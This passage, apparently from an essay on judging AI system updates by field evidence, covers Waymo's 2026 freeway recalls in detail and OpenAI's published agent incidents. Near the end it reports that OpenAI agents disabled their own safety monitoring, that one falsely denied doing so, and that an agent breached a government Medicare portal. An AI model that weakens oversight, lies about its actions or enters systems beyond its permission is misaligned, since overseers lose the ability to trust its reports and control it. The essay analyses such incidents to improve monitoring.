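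For example, a company might get permission to retrain its scan-reading software on images from new brands of scanner, as long as the software still finds at least 90% of tumours on a fixed test set and does no worse on images from the old scanners. If a retrained version finds only 88%, the company can't release it under the plan. This makes the fourth premise of the argument for release more realistic, since the system may change only within limits that the regulator has examined. The plan doesn't help with changes in the world, and it covers only the software changes the company foresaw, so an urgent repair for a surprising failure may well fall outside it.

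### The Waymo recalls of 2026

American carmakers do not need federal approval to update driving software. If a safety defect appears, they must report it and fix it through a recall. For a robotaxi company that owns all its cars, a recall can consist of a filing and a remote software update.

Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in November 2025. It filed one recall over closed freeway lanes in June 2026 and another in November. The dates for the first recall come from the filings with NHTSA. Wilkins (2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*) and Rivers report what the second filing contains.

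| Date in 2026 | Events | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned work zones in Phoenix six times | Restricts freeway driving until it has improved how cars learn of closures and respond to them |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes where construction is under way | Restricts freeway driving again the next day and decides on 8 June to file a recall |
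| 16 to 29 June | | Installs new software on all driverless cars and starts returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Issues another update on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter lanes closed with cones | |
| Mid-November | California bars the cars from its freeways | Stops freeway trips nationwide and files the second recall on 19 November |

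The April and May failures were different. The Phoenix closures were planned, so better information about closures could have kept the cars away. In the Bay Area, according to the filing, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The April measures might not have prevented the second fault, because a car could detect the cones correctly and still drive between them to avoid another hazard.

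The June remedy was broader. The first filing with NHTSA, dated 17 June, only outlines it, but the 2 July update lists better recognition of construction zones, a higher priority for avoiding them, and lower speed when a car detects that it may be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. The filing does not mention any test results that the company required before the cars returned to freeways.

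It is hard to judge whether the June remedy reduced the problem, because the recalls count wrong entries but not the closures that the cars passed correctly. If the cars had encountered 500 closures before the remedy and 5,000 after it, the 13 entries before and 11 after would mean the error rate fell from 2.6% to 0.2%. If they had encountered only 400 after it, the rate would have stayed about the same. An indicator of the kind UL 4600 requires would settle this, because it divides the errors by the number of closures.

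A company can use the counts to estimate how long to wait before trusting an update. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every four or five days, so there was a good chance of a few quiet days after the update of 6 November even if it had changed nothing. Two weeks without an incident would have been reasonable evidence of improvement, since an unchanged system would have had only a 5% chance of going that long without one. But several cars may enter the same closed lane on the same evening. If the eight incidents occurred at only three closures, the company would need to wait about five weeks for equally strong evidence.

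The second recall that Waymo filed on 19 November concerns police who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then temporarily hidden from its view. The car apparently stopped as directed, then drove on when it could no longer detect the officer. Waymo had already finished updating its cars on 6 November.

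This fault resembles an earlier one described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), in which Waymo cars stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights but set off again before the lights went out or the stop arm retracted. All the affected cars had received the software remedy when the report was filed in December 2025. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA began investigating in November 2026 whether the remedy had failed, because most of the reported violations came after it.

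In both cases, the car stopped correctly but did not stay stopped. The two faults may be unrelated in the software, but one general requirement would cover both: a car that has stopped for a reason must not set off until it has evidence that the reason has gone. This requirement would also cover the robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian after losing track of her.

### Incidents with OpenAI's agents

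OpenAI's published incidents are a second source of evidence from use. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports a total of 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October 2026, most from May or June. In June, an agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September, and that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable.

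As with the recalls, the list can't give a failure rate, because it doesn't include how much work the agents did in total. Nineteen cases could be a tiny fraction of that work, and they are only the ones OpenAI noticed and chose to publish. They still show what can go wrong, and testers can turn each one into a set of related new tests.

AI agents can sometimes interfere with their own monitoring, a problem that robotaxis do not have. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. When agents can change their monitoring, a fall in recorded incidents might mean that the agents had improved or that the monitoring had got worse. Field indicators for agents therefore need records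 that the agents cannot alter, such as logs kept by the companies whose systems they enter.

### Learning in the field at other people's risk

Hogan is optimistic about the recalls. He writes that companies face endless questions about how to behave among other road users and will have to solve them as they come up, much as people learn to drive. Waymo can give every car a new lesson within two weeks, whereas a person learns only for themselves. The closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and the company restricted freeway driving the day after the seven entries in May. Its cars also have far fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers. If Waymo had kept its cars off the road until it had foreseen every odd situation, people would have had more crashes in the meantime.

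But the connection that spreads lessons also spreads mistakes. Seven human drivers would be unlikely to make the same error between the same kind of cones on one day. Hogan's own story also weakens his comparison. He behaved acceptably at his first roadblock without needing a lesson about roadblocks, because he already had a general sense of what to do behind a police car with its lights on.

Some of the people at risk also have far more choice than others. A passenger in one of the Bay Area cars told The Washington Times (2026) that it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. He had chosen to ride in a robotaxi, but the construction workers behind the cones had made no such choice. Rivers reports that California's regulator had those workers in mind when it called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety."

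Koopman and Widen note that the federal regulator has historically looked for specific patterns of dangerous behaviour and has not weighed them against a vehicle's overall record.

Field learning is easier to defend for the obstructed officer than for the closed lanes. Careful designers could fail to foresee that a car would stop for an officer and then lose sight of them, and one collision led to a repair across the fleet. Closed lanes were a well-known hazard. In 2024, Koopman and Widen had already described a robotaxi that drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo also knew that its own cars had the problem. It could have kept passengers off the freeways and tested each remedy with trained drivers at the wheel. It took similar precautions for floods, tightening its weather limits and updating its maps while it worked on a lasting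 repair, according to NHTSA.

If the software drove past 300 varied closures in such a test without trying to enter one, its error rate would be below about 1% per closure, with 95% confidence. A fleet that passes 1,000 closures a month could still make up to ten wrong entries a month at that rate, which is too many. After 3,000 closures without an error, the limit would be one a month. Test drivers could reach that number in 100 nights by passing 30 closures a night, with someone ready to brake before the car reached the workers.
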